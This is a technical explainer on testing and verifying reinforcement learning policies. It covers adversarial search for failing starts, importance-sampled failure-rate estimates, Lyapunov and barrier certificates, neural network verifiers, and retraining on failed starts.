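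They also tested a driving policy. Each starting state is the shape of a race track, described by 12 numbers, and the policy fails if it hits a wall. The batches contained 1,000 tracks. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure across five policies, with the range in brackets. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability.

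| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random starts | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| First failure, starts that failed in training | No failure found | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| First failure, predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median computing time for a humanoid search fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The savings held with different batch sizes. The humanoid median was 173 episodes with batches of 1,000 and 11 episodes with batches of 100,000.

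Testing a policy only on starting states where it failed during training can miss other failures, as the second row of the table shows. One of the five humanoid policies no longer fell from any start that had caused a fall during training, but it still fell from others.

A median of 33 episodes also means that the chosen starts led to a fall only about 3% of the time, even though they were thousands of times riskier than ordinary starts. A single fall therefore doesn't mean the policy's value from that start is near zero, which is another reason to rerun the policy from there with fresh random seeds.

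### From finding failures to counting them

Because the adversary picks starts where the agent is likely to fail, those starts can't be used directly to estimate the failure rate under $\rho$. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which still requires deciding how much more often to draw the risky starts than under $\rho$.

Let $q$ be the distribution from which the tester draws. The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that covers all possible failures, so the tester can choose the one with the smallest variance. That means minimising the mean square of a weighted result, which is $\int \rho^2 f/q$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

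$$\left(\int \rho\sqrt{f}\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{\rho\sqrt{f}}{\sqrt{q}}\cdot\sqrt{q}\right)^2 \le \int \frac{\rho^2 f}{q}\cdot\int q = \int \frac{\rho^2 f}{q},$$

and the two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to $\rho\sqrt{f}$. A start that is 100 times as likely to fail should come up 10 times as often as it would at random.

Suppose 1% of starts fail with probability 0.25 and the rest with probability 0.0001. Why shouldn't the tester draw the first group 100 times as often?

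| Extra weight given to risky starts | Share of episodes from the risky 1% | Variance per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None (random sampling) | 1% | 0.00259 |
| In proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ | 34% | 0.00022 |
| In proportion to $f$ | 96% | 0.00259 |

Drawing in proportion to $f$ is no better than drawing at random. Nearly all the episodes go to the risky starts, and on the rare occasions when one of the others fails, its weight is so large that it upsets the whole estimate. The square root lies exactly between the two and cuts the variance by a factor of 12. (If each start always fails or always succeeds, $f$ is 0 or 1, the square root makes no difference, and a perfect predictor would draw only failing starts.)

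The tester draws a start from $\rho$, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(s)}$, and runs an episode from each accepted start. Each failure counts as $1/\sqrt{f(s)}$. The tester then divides the total by the number of episodes and multiplies the result by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large random sample of starts. Computing this average needs no further episodes.

Uesato and colleagues also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. Using the predictor, they chose a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they would have chosen by random testing. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so simply picking the last version would have been a poor choice.

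### What the predictor assumes

All of this relies on the earlier versions failing in ways related to the final policy's failures. Uesato and colleagues explain the idea with a failure probability that splits into two factors,

$$f(s,\theta) = g(s)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ describes how difficult the start is and $h$ how fragile the version $\theta$ of the policy is. A weak version provides many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor may get $h$ badly wrong for the final version, but that multiplies every prediction by the same number and so changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the estimate.

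The method is much weaker if the final policy fails in a way that earlier versions did not. Suppose that it always fails from a region containing 0.1% of starts, that the earlier versions were safe there, and that the predictor therefore estimates a failure probability of 0.0001 in that region. If $\sqrt{f}$ averages 0.1 over all starts, guided sampling picks a start from the region in only one episode in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 guided episodes has about a 10% chance of hitting it, compared with 63% for random sampling. A single hit would also add 0.01 to the estimated failure rate, ten times the region's true contribution.

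Uesato and colleagues could rule this out in their own experiments because they had measured the true failure rates by brute force, with 5 million episodes per driving policy and 20 million for the humanoid. Most testers can't do that. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods side by side and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. If failures are too rare for random testing to find several, the tester still has to trust the assumption.

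In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents navigating three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. On average the agents did as well as people. The researchers then searched for maze layouts that made an agent fail, and found that agents could miss the goal completely even in surprisingly simple mazes. Mazes where one agent failed also tended to make other agents fail, including those with a very different architecture. If failures carry over between separately trained networks, they plausibly also carry over between two stages of the same training run.

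That is also a reason to share known failures. Before starting any search, a tester can try the new agent on mazes that last year's agent failed. The new agent may pass them all and still have other failures, as the humanoid policy did after it stopped failing in the old cases.

### Screening out invalid scenarios

An adversary that controls another car can cause crashes that no driver could avoid, for example by swerving into the controller's path a metre ahead. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore check the recording of every crash against three rules. They count a crash as valid unless the other car cut in without leaving the safe distance, braked in front of the controller's car when the gap was already too small, or accelerated into the controller's car from behind.

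They first train an adversary by reinforcement learning to cause valid crashes from a narrow range of starts, with both cars travelling at 25 metres per second. An evolutionary search then varies the starts, including each car's position, lane, heading and speed. During this search, the adversary's car repeats a sequence of actions that caused a crash in the first stage, while the controller under test still reacts freely.

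Each method in their comparison had a budget of 4,000, which the two-stage search split into 3,000 for training the adversary and 1,000 for searching over starts. According to the paper's summary, the two-stage search found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone, though the detailed results give 78% for one of the two controllers. For that controller, searching for starts by evolution found 31% more failures than searching at random. Many of the failures were similar, and the roughly 200 distinct failures for each controller fell into about 12 groups when sorted by the sequence of events that led up to them. Evolution did not clearly find more groups than random search, so it may mostly have produced more examples of the same kinds of failure.

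The choice of score also had a large effect. An adversary that learned to react to the controller, but was rewarded for any crash, found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search that fixed all the other car's actions in advance.

As published, the three rules seem to allow unsafe starting states, because they cover what the other car does but not where the two cars begin. Suppose the controller's car starts 9 metres behind the other one, at 29 metres per second against 20. It closes almost 2 metres during the reaction time and about 8 more while braking at the assumed rate to match the other car's speed, so braking alone can't prevent a crash. If the other car drives on, none of the rules applies and the crash counts as valid. A tester could exclude such starts by also requiring the safe distance, about 55 metres here, at the first step.

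### A general tool

Most environments have no proper way to put the simulator into a chosen state, so many testers have to write code to do it. Gimitest does part of this work by wrapping the two functions that nearly all reinforcement learning environments share, which reset an episode and advance it by a step. The tester can then set the state and run checks at either point. Gimitest also logs the states, actions and rewards, which helps testers catch cases where the simulator did not start in the requested state.

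Gimitest works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, a similar library for tasks with several agents. It can also alter what the policy observes, which is useful for testing against faulty sensors. The tester has to supply the search method and the definition of a failure. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limit for searches that need hundreds of thousands of episodes. Its developers have not studied how it works with separate simulators such as Carla, which is widely used for self-driving cars.

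### Whether extreme starts matter

The usual objection to worst-case testing is that the search will find starting states that never occur in practice. A policy may score terribly because of one unrealistic arrangement of joints, and a developer may then spend months on that case or make the policy worse in ordinary use. Humeniuk and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier driving tests, which treated all collisions as equally valuable.

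This objection works well against a badly chosen start set, but less well against searching. The humanoid starts were all poses that another policy had held without falling, and the search drew them from the same distribution as ordinary testing. The search still found failures that random testing would usually have missed for days. Ruderman and colleagues' mazes were simple, and the opponents in AIhub's account didn't look challenging to human observers. Unusual starts can also be easy to bring about, like the kitchens that Wang and Liu altered by moving a few ingredients.

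Rare failures can still be realistic. A policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes will fall about nine times in a million. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, one failure in 50 million miles is too many, even though the average score over any practical number of test drives would be excellent.

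The objection is strongest when the bad starts all lie at the edge of the allowed range. $W$ then mainly reflects where the tester happened to put the edge, so reporting it for two or three different ranges is more honest than reporting a single figure. For a bad start elsewhere, the tester can draw a few hundred more starts around it to find how far the failing region extends, then calculate how often $\rho$ would produce a start inside it. A region that comes up once in 1,000 episodes needs fixing before use, but one that comes up once in a trillion may not, unless someone could put the system there on purpose.

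## Proving a minimum score for every start in a region

A search can only lower the upper bound on the worst-case score $W$, so a lower bound requires a proof, like the earlier one that used a grid and a Lipschitz constant. The methods below use the equations of the system and the policy instead, so the tester doesn't need to know how steeply the value changes between starts.

A proof covers every start in the set, including those that random sampling has no chance of drawing, such as a pendulum hanging exactly still. But the proof is always about a model, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the real system departs from the model's equations or a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit.

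### A proof in one dimension

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, a cart's distance in metres from its target. At each step the policy moves the cart back by half that distance, but by no more than 0.1, while a gust of wind moves it by up to 0.05 either way:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \mathrm{clip}(0.5x_t, \pm 0.1) + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.05.$$

The cart can start anywhere from −1 to 1. While $x$ is above 0.2, half of it is more than 0.1, so the policy's move is exactly 0.1. The wind can change that by at most 0.05 in either direction, so $x$ falls by at least 0.05 per step and by at most 0.15, which is too little to overshoot the target. The same argument works for $x$ below −0.2. The farthest starts are 0.8 metres from the target, so the cart reaches it in at most $0.8/0.05 = 16$ steps.

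Once the cart is within 0.2, it stays within 0.2. At each step, the policy halves the distance and the wind adds at most 0.05, so the next distance is at most 0.15.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the cart earns 1 point for each step that ends within 0.2 of the target. Steps 16 to 100 all earn a point, so $W$ is at least 85. The argument allowed for the worst possible wind at every step, so every episode scores at least 85. This makes 85 a cautious bound on $W$, which is an expected value. If the wind is uniformly random, the expected score from the farthest start is about 92.

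### Following a whole set of starts

Forward reachability runs the policy from all the starts at once:

1. Begin with a box that contains every start.
2. Calculate a new box that is certain to contain every state the system can reach from the first one in a single step.
3. Repeat from the new box until the end of the episode.
4. Find the lowest reward possible in each box, and add these up with the usual discounting. No start can have a lower return than this total.

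For the cart, the interval from −1 to 1 becomes −0.95 to 0.95 after one step and −0.2 to 0.2 after 16. The next interval, −0.15 to 0.15, lies inside the one before it, so all later intervals do too. Without this nesting, the calculation covers only the steps the tester computes.

If the boxes are larger than necessary, the result is still true but can be useless. Suppose a program works out the ranges of the cart's position and the policy's move separately, ignoring that a cart at 1 always moves back by 0.1. The position is at most 1, the move is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the wind adds at most 0.05, so the computed upper bound on the next position is 1.15. The interval grows at every step and reaches ±3.4 after 16 steps.

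Splitting the box helps because the move is always 0.1 for starts between 0.9 and 1, and the same program correctly puts the next position between 0.75 and 0.95.

### A quantity that falls at every step

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy makes $V$ fall at every step, the system moves towards the goal. The tester only has to check that $V$ falls over one step from each state, because it then falls along the whole trajectory. The cart proof used $V(x) = |x|$, which falls until the cart is close to the target.

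A system's region of attraction is the set of starts from which it converges to its goal. This set may not include every start where $V$ falls. Suppose $V(x,y) = x^2 + 4y^2$ falls everywhere in the square where $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1. A trajectory could still move from $(0, 0.9)$, where $V$ is 3.24, to $(1.5, 0)$, where $V$ is 2.25. The second point is outside the square, where $V$ has not been shown to fall. Trajectories that start where $V < 1$ can't leave the square, because those starts form an ellipse inside it and $V$ would have to rise for a trajectory to leave the ellipse. But the ellipse covers only 39% of the square.

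When $V$ is a neural network, its shape outside the checked box also matters. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a larger box that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the checked box. They find the lowest value of $V$ in the region between the two boxes and certify the starts in the checked box where $V$ is below that value.

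To prove a minimum score, the tester needs to show how fast the policy converges, because eventual convergence could take longer than the episode. If $V$ falls by at least a fraction $\kappa$ per step, it is at most $(1-\kappa)^t V(x_0)$ after $t$ steps. If the penalty at each step is also no more than the current $V$, the total penalty is at most $V(x_0)/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and a start where $V$ is 1, the return is at least −10.

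For a mechanical system, energy is often a good first guess for $V$. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the policy's expected future cost, which reinforcement learning already provides. If every state except the goal has a positive cost and there is no discounting, the expected future cost falls at each step by that step's cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it falls only if the current step's cost is more than $1-\gamma$ times the expected future cost. A trained network only approximates the expected future cost, so the tester still has to check that the approximation falls.

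If the wind never stops, the cart can't settle at exactly zero. The condition then becomes

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_t) + \nu,$$

where $\nu$ limits what a disturbance can add, and in the long run $V$ comes down to about $\nu/\kappa$ or less. Within 0.2 of the target, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.05$, so the cart ends up within about 0.1. A tester who wanted one $\kappa$ for all starts from −1 to 1 would have to use 0.1, and could then prove only that the cart ends up within about 0.5.

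### A boundary that trajectories cannot cross

Some tasks only require the system to stay out of certain states. A barrier certificate is a function $h$ that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in a region around the starts. For a system that changes continuously in time, the usual condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h \quad \text{wherever } h \ge 0,$$

for some positive $\alpha$. Well inside the region, $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all, so the trajectory can't cross.

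The cart example shows how a barrier proof differs from a Lyapunov proof. Let $h(x) = 1 - |x|$, and let the wind move the cart by up to 0.1 instead of 0.05. The wind can now cancel the policy's move and hold the cart at 1 forever, but can't push it farther. The barrier proof succeeds even though the cart may never get near its target. Such a proof would be enough in Cart Pole, where a policy gets the full score by keeping the cart and pole within their limits. It wouldn't be useful in Mountain Car, where a car can stay safe forever without leaving the valley.

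*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates of both kinds and automatic proof checkers to test them, so a bad proposal doesn't produce a false guarantee. It checks each certificate against one particular policy, whereas some other work checks only that a suitable action exists in every state. The existence check shows that a good policy is possible, but a tester needs the policy-specific check because the policy under test may choose other actions.

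### Bounding a neural network over a box

All three methods require bounds on some expression over a box of states. For a Lyapunov proof, for example, $V(x_t) - V(x_{t+1})$ must be positive, and this expression contains the policy network, the dynamics and perhaps a second network for $V$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one widely used verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this:

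1. It searches the box for a counterexample, moving many trial states in the direction that makes the expression smaller.
2. If it finds none, it replaces each nonlinear operation with two linear bounds, one above and one below.
3. It combines these, working backwards from the output, into one linear function that is never higher than the whole expression. The minimum of a linear function over a box is always at a corner, so it is easy to calculate. If it is positive, the proof for that box is finished.
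4. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half.

Linear bounds track how quantities depend on each other, which separate ranges do not. For the cart, the line $0.1 + (x-1)/6$ is at or below the policy's move for every $x$ from −1 to 1. Subtracting this line from $x$ and adding 0.05 for the wind gives a next position of at most 0.95. This is the true maximum, found without any splitting, whereas separate ranges gave a bound of 1.15.

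Splitting is still necessary for larger networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, the best straight line above its output is 0.75 too high at an input of 0. If the input ranges only from 0 to 3, the unit is linear and the bound has no error. Smaller boxes narrow the input ranges, so more units are linear within each box. The verifier can split the longest side of a box, or the side along which the linear bound changes most, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

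If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown", which isn't evidence that the policy fails. Even a counterexample may show only that the tester chose a poor $V$, because the policy can reach the goal from a state where $V$ briefly rises.

Other verifiers treat ReLU units exactly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli assign an on/off variable to every unit that might switch, and a solver then looks for the largest possible rise in $V$ in each cell. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the states into pieces on which $V$ is linear. If $V$ is positive at every corner of a piece, it is positive throughout that piece. In one two-variable problem, a network with eight units produced 16 pieces. Ten of them contained violations, which the method can use to retrain $V$.

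Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a function is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly. Better software can therefore make many proofs faster, but probably not all.

### From a pendulum to a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues worked with an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables and a motor too weak to recover once the rod leans too far. They checked $V$ on a grid, with a Lipschitz allowance of $L\tau$ for states up to a distance $\tau$ from a grid point. Here $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the change in $V$ over one step, which they calculate as

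$$L = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v,$$

from the Lipschitz constants of $V$, the dynamics and the policy. If these are 1, 1 and 5, $L$ is 7, and with $\tau = 0.01$, $V$ has to fall by more than 0.07 at every grid point. Close to the goal $V$ is itself smaller than that, so the check can't succeed there, and the method needs a policy that is already known to work in a small region around the goal.

The pendulum model was deliberately wrong, with too little mass and no friction. A Gaussian process learned the model's errors from data and gave a range for each prediction, and $V$ had to fall for every value in the range. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the first one and lay inside the true region of attraction. The theory gives a probability that the whole region is correct, but the experiment used narrower ranges that apply to each state separately, so the probability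 that its whole region is correct is uncertain.

Later work replaced the fixed grid with boxes of varying size, using smaller ones only where the proof required them. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) used α,β-CROWN for this and searched for the largest provable region by bisection, raising the limit on $V$ after each success and lowering it after each failure.

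In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoid most of that repetition by adjusting the limits during a single proof. They train the policy and $V$ together, first on states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and then on counterexamples. The volumes in the table depend on each system's units, so they cannot be compared between rows.

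| System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Computing time | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | Region of attraction with a volume of about 2,950 | 3.6 seconds | Simulated runs converged |
| Cart Pole | 4 | Region of attraction with a volume of about 306 | 21 hours | Simulated runs converged |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | The system never leaves one smaller set of states | 58 hours | No counterexample found in a much larger region |
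| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | Nothing | None given | Over a million simulated runs converged |

The pendulum's certified region is about six times as large as the best earlier one in the comparison, and Cart Pole's is about 330 times as large. Both proofs show only that the system reaches a small set around the goal, because the condition on $V$ can fail very close to the goal. dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took 25 minutes on the same pendulum and returned no answer on Cart Pole.

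For the drone in three dimensions, longer searches often still found states where $V$ increased. If the starts were drawn independently from the region, a million successful runs imply, with 95% confidence, that at most about three in a million starts fail.

A policy can also pass every simulated test but fail the proof. When Li and colleagues left out training on counterexamples, the policies for Cart Pole and the six-variable drone passed every simulated test, but none passed the search for counterexamples to $V$. With the full training, all the Cart Pole policies passed both. The policies trained without counterexamples may have been nearly as good, but they lacked a $V$ that could be used to prove it.

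### Why the certified region is too small

A start outside the certified region may still be safe. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a neural controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball in the air, a task with three state variables. The controller passed dReal's check, and $V$ fell over a larger set of states than the proof covered. The paper suggests from this that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified one. That is plausible, but a trajectory can leave such a set while $V$ is still falling, so only simulation or another proof could confirm it.

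Part of the problem is the shape of $V$. Some of Ledesma Martin and Pauli's networks keep $V$ between two multiples of the squared distance from the goal:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\nu^2\|x\|^2.$$

This guarantees that $V$ is positive away from the goal, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. But it also means the farthest point on the boundary of a certified region is at most $\nu/\mu$ times as far from the goal as the nearest point. If $\nu/\mu$ is 3 and the true region is a strip ten times as long as it is wide, the certified region can't reach the ends.

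The checked box can also be too small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge it by checking successive rings around it, without retraining the policy or $V$.

If the certified region covers only part of $S_0$, the proof gives a minimum score for that part but no lower bound on $W$. It still makes testing more efficient, because the tester can skip the certified region and draw starts only from outside it, as Ray and Thakkar did with their safety monitor. It makes sense to report the proven starts separately from those that have only passed a test.

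### Contact, cameras and larger robots

Hopper has 12 state variables, as many as the drone for which there was no proof. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to the multiplications in the Lyapunov condition, which are hard to bound tightly with linear functions. Splitting boxes into smaller ones helps, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of points in a grid does.

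Hopper's contact with the ground also makes such a proof harder. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, and Yarbrough and colleagues assume that they are continuously differentiable, but a foot's velocity changes almost instantly when it lands. A simulator with slightly soft ground may technically meet these conditions, though the change would be so steep that the bounds would probably be too loose to use. One could treat each pattern of contact as a separate system and prove that the switches between them are safe, but this adds a good deal of work.

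The verifier can handle convolutional layers and transformers, but if a policy uses a camera, a proof about every starting position also needs a formula for the image the camera would record from each one. Giving every pixel its own range of brightness doesn't solve this, because the ranges would also allow a vast number of images that no camera could take, and the policy may well fail on some of them. None of the proofs above covers anything like the LIBERO models.

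### When the model is wrong

Suppose the motor on the real cart can move it only 0.04 per step instead of 0.1. A steady wind of 0.05 would then push a cart at position 1 farther and farther away. The proof would still hold for the model but not for the real cart.

A tester can allow for a modest error in the model by adding it to the disturbance limit. If the motor might be up to 0.04 weaker than modeled, the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.09. The distance then falls by at least 0.01 per step, and the cart is within 0.2 after 80 steps instead of 16. In the 100-step task, the guaranteed score drops from 85 to 21.

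Some kinds of noise have no maximum size. If the wind is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, its magnitude exceeds 0.05 in about 1.2% of steps, so the assumption fails at least once in 18% of runs of 16 steps. Most of those runs would still succeed, but the proof doesn't cover them.

A probability is the more natural guarantee here. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, derive one for systems whose equations are unknown. They estimate the distribution of the next state from samples of what happens after each action. After dividing the states into cells, they give each cell a set of possible distributions, wide enough to allow for limited data and for differences within the cell. They then choose a policy and calculate its chance of success, assuming the worst distribution in each set.

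The method gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely from each start. If success counts as a return of 1 and failure as 0, $W$ is at least the smallest of the lower bounds, at a stated level of confidence in the data. The method builds its own policy from a finite list of actions, so a tester couldn't apply it unchanged to an arbitrary trained network. Gracia and Lahijanian demonstrated it on a temperature control task, which is far simpler than controlling a walking robot.

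A developer who can't prove anything about a trained policy can combine it with a simpler controller that has a proof. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use a fallback controller that provably reaches the goal, perhaps slowly, and stays there. At each step, their wrapper uses the trained policy's own value estimates to decide which of the two acts. They prove that, under their assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal, and they bound the probability that it takes longer than a given time. The wrapper needs no model of the system while it runs, but someone still has to prove that the fallback works. It doesn't prevent unsafe states on the way to the goal. A tester who needs that guarantee would have to prove a barrier for the two controllers together.

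## Retraining on failed starts and testing again

When a test or search finds starts from which a policy fails, developers usually train the policy further from those starts and test it again. The extra training can worsen behaviour that was fine before, and a careless retest can make the policy look fixed when it has only learned to handle those particular starts.

### Why training can start somewhere else

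The starting distribution for evaluation, $\rho$, depends on the claim the tester wants to make, but the one for training, $\mu$, only has to produce a good policy, so it doesn't need to be realistic.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, and every evaluation episode starts in cell 1. The robot earns nothing until it reaches cell 5, where it stays and earns 1 point per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best possible score is $0.9^4/(1-0.9) = 6.56$.

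The current policy moves left in every cell, so in cell 1 it pushes against the wall. If it moved right once from cell 1, it would turn back at cell 2 and still earn nothing. Training from cell 1 alone therefore gives no signal to change the policy. From cell 4, a single move to the right earns 9 points. Once the policy has learned to go right in cell 4, going right in cell 3 also earns points, and the policy can then learn to go right in cell 2 and finally in cell 1.

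Random exploration would eventually find the goal from cell 1 too, but slowly. A policy that moves right 10% of the time takes about 9,200 steps on average to get from cell 1 to cell 5. If it starts in cell 4, it reaches the goal on its first move in one episode out of ten.

### How the guarantee depends on the training starts

Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, summarize a result that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. The limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best score is proportional to the largest ratio between the time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability that training starts there. One version of the bound is

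$$J_\rho(\pi^*) - J_\rho(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Its terms are:

- $J_\rho(\pi^*) - J_\rho(\pi)$, the gap between the best possible average score and the policy's own, both from the evaluation starts.
- $d^*(s)$, the share of time that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends in state $s$ when it starts from $\rho$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$.
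- $\mu(s)$, the probability that a training episode starts in $s$.
- $\varepsilon$, the improvement still available in training. In each state, take the most the policy could gain by changing its action once and then carrying on as before. Then average these gains over the states the policy visits when it starts from $\mu$.

To prove this, let $g(s)$ be the largest gain from a single change of action in $s$, and let $d_\mu(s)$ be the share of time the policy spends in $s$ during training, so that $\varepsilon = \sum_s d_\mu(s)\,g(s)$. The gap in scores is at most $\sum_s d^*(s)\,g(s)/(1-\gamma)$, because an optimal policy can't gain more than $g(s)$ in any state it visits. The sum $\sum_s d^*(s)\,g(s)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $d^*(s)/d_\mu(s)$, and $d_\mu(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, since the first step of each episode contributes that much.

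In the corridor, an optimal policy spends 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% and 65.6% of its discounted time in cells 1 to 5.

| Training starts | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| Always cell 1 | Infinite |
| Cell 1 in 90% of episodes, each other cell in 2.5% | 26.2 |
| Each cell in 20% of episodes | 3.3 |
| In proportion to the optimal policy's time | 1 |

With training starts only in cell 1, the left-moving policy has $\varepsilon = 0$ even though its score is 6.56 below the best. The bound allows this because the ratio is infinite. With any of the other three choices of training starts, a policy with $\varepsilon = 0$ must be optimal. With uniform starts, an $\varepsilon$ below 0.0003 guarantees a score within 0.1 of the best, but the 90% mixture requires an $\varepsilon$ eight times smaller.

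Agarwal and colleagues proved the policy-gradient form. If the policy can set its action probabilities separately in each state, $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is the fastest rate at which the training score can rise as the policy shifts towards any other policy. Gradient ascent stops when this rate reaches zero, which can happen at a very poor policy if the training starts leave out states that matter. Bhandari and Russo also assume that the starts cover the state space when they show that gradient ascent has no bad stopping points in certain problems.

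A developer can also use the bound to fix one failed start, by letting $\rho$ put all its probability there. An optimal policy beginning from that start spends its time along a good route out, so the training starts should cover the whole route. Using only the failed start would be like training from cell 1.

Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated task of tidying objects on a table. Training from states that an optimal policy visits was faster than training from the ordinary starts and improved final performance by nearly 18%, with both policies tested from the ordinary starts. Developers seldom have an optimal policy, so the researchers' method uses a few demonstrations instead. It trains a second policy to return the robot to states like those in the demonstrations before each new attempt. This suits real robots because software can't reset them to an arbitrary state.

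### What a limited policy gives up

The bound covers policies that can be improved in one state without affecting the others, but changing a neural network's behavior in one state often changes it in others too. Training also weights each state's error by how often the policy visits it, as Tavakoli and colleagues point out, so new starts change which errors count most in training.

Adding starts to improve a network's value estimate for one state can worsen its estimate for another. In an extreme case, the network must give the same value to two states whose true values are 1 and 0. If 90% of training time is in the first state, the output with the smallest mean squared error is 0.9, which is off by 0.1 in that state. If extra starts in the second state make the two equally common, the best output is 0.5, and the error in the first state grows to 0.5.

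This is a good reason to mix failed starts with ordinary ones and to keep their share small at first. In their experiments, Tavakoli and colleagues took only 10% of the training steps from restarted episodes. On two of the four tasks, those episodes lasted 10 steps instead of 1,000. They report better performance from the original starts on all four tasks, with the largest gains where rewards were hard to find.

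They also describe how episodes with easy goals soon fill a store of restarts if the goal changes between episodes and the store keeps the highest-scoring ones. They therefore limited how many restarts could descend from the same original episode. A store of failures could also fill up with hundreds of starts from one failing region, so a limit per region makes sense there too.

### Repairing the Overcooked agents

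Wang and Liu followed the whole sequence of attack, retraining and retest in Overcooked, the cooking game in which a few misplaced ingredients can ruin an agent's performance. Their attack makes up to three changes to the starting kitchen. (Putting any number of onions in an empty pot counts as one change.)

The attack chooses its changes by recording the agent's ordinary games and using the gradient of the agent's network to estimate how much each possible change would lower the probability of the actions the agent took. It then combines the changes with the largest estimated effects. This is much faster than playing a game from every altered kitchen, but it ignores how one changed action affects what the agent sees next. The attack also leaves out changes that often occur in ordinary play, since the agent has probably learned to handle those.

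Training an agent from these kitchens is difficult if it scores close to zero, because it rarely sees a reward to learn from. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore has two phases:

1. **Imitation.** They record 20 games by the original agent and add the changed objects to the recorded states. A copy of the agent learns to act in the altered kitchens roughly as the original did in the ordinary one, and to keep its old behaviour in the ordinary one.
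2. **Reinforcement learning.** The copy then plays from a mixture of the standard kitchen, five adversarial kitchens and five random ones, for 8 million steps. The original training took 10 million.

In the first phase, they soften the original agent's action probabilities for the altered kitchens. If the agent chose one of two actions with probability 0.88, the copy's target for that action would be about 0.79. An exact copy might ignore the new objects, whereas a less certain one can still learn to use or avoid them.

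The table shows mean scores on Clear Division, one of six kitchen layouts, with five agents per method. Each agent played 100 games from every altered kitchen.

| Training | Standard kitchen | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra self-play | 549.5 | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| RADIAL, which protects against small observation errors | 303.5 | 39.7 | 25.3 |
| Diverse starts | 540.4 | 242.7 | 114.1 |
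| Boosted Adversarial Training | 612.2 | 364.9 | 247.8 |

Extra self-play, which adds training from the standard kitchen only, left the agents almost helpless after random changes. Diverse starts uses the same mixture of kitchens as the two-phase method but skips the imitation phase. Under attack, extra self-play scored 4.9, diverse starts 114.1 and the two-phase method 247.8, so diverse starts achieved about 45% of the two-phase method's improvement over extra self-play.

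The benefit of the imitation phase varied by layout. Under attack, the two-phase method scored 196.3 on the Cross layout, against 90.8 for diverse starts, but the two were close on Double Counters and Matrix. Diverse starts scored higher on Coordination Ring (221.1 against 197.2) and Double Rings (153.7 against 138.0). These scores have standard errors of 11 to 15 points, so both leads may be due to chance. From both standard and randomly changed kitchens, the two-phase method had the higher mean score on all six layouts.

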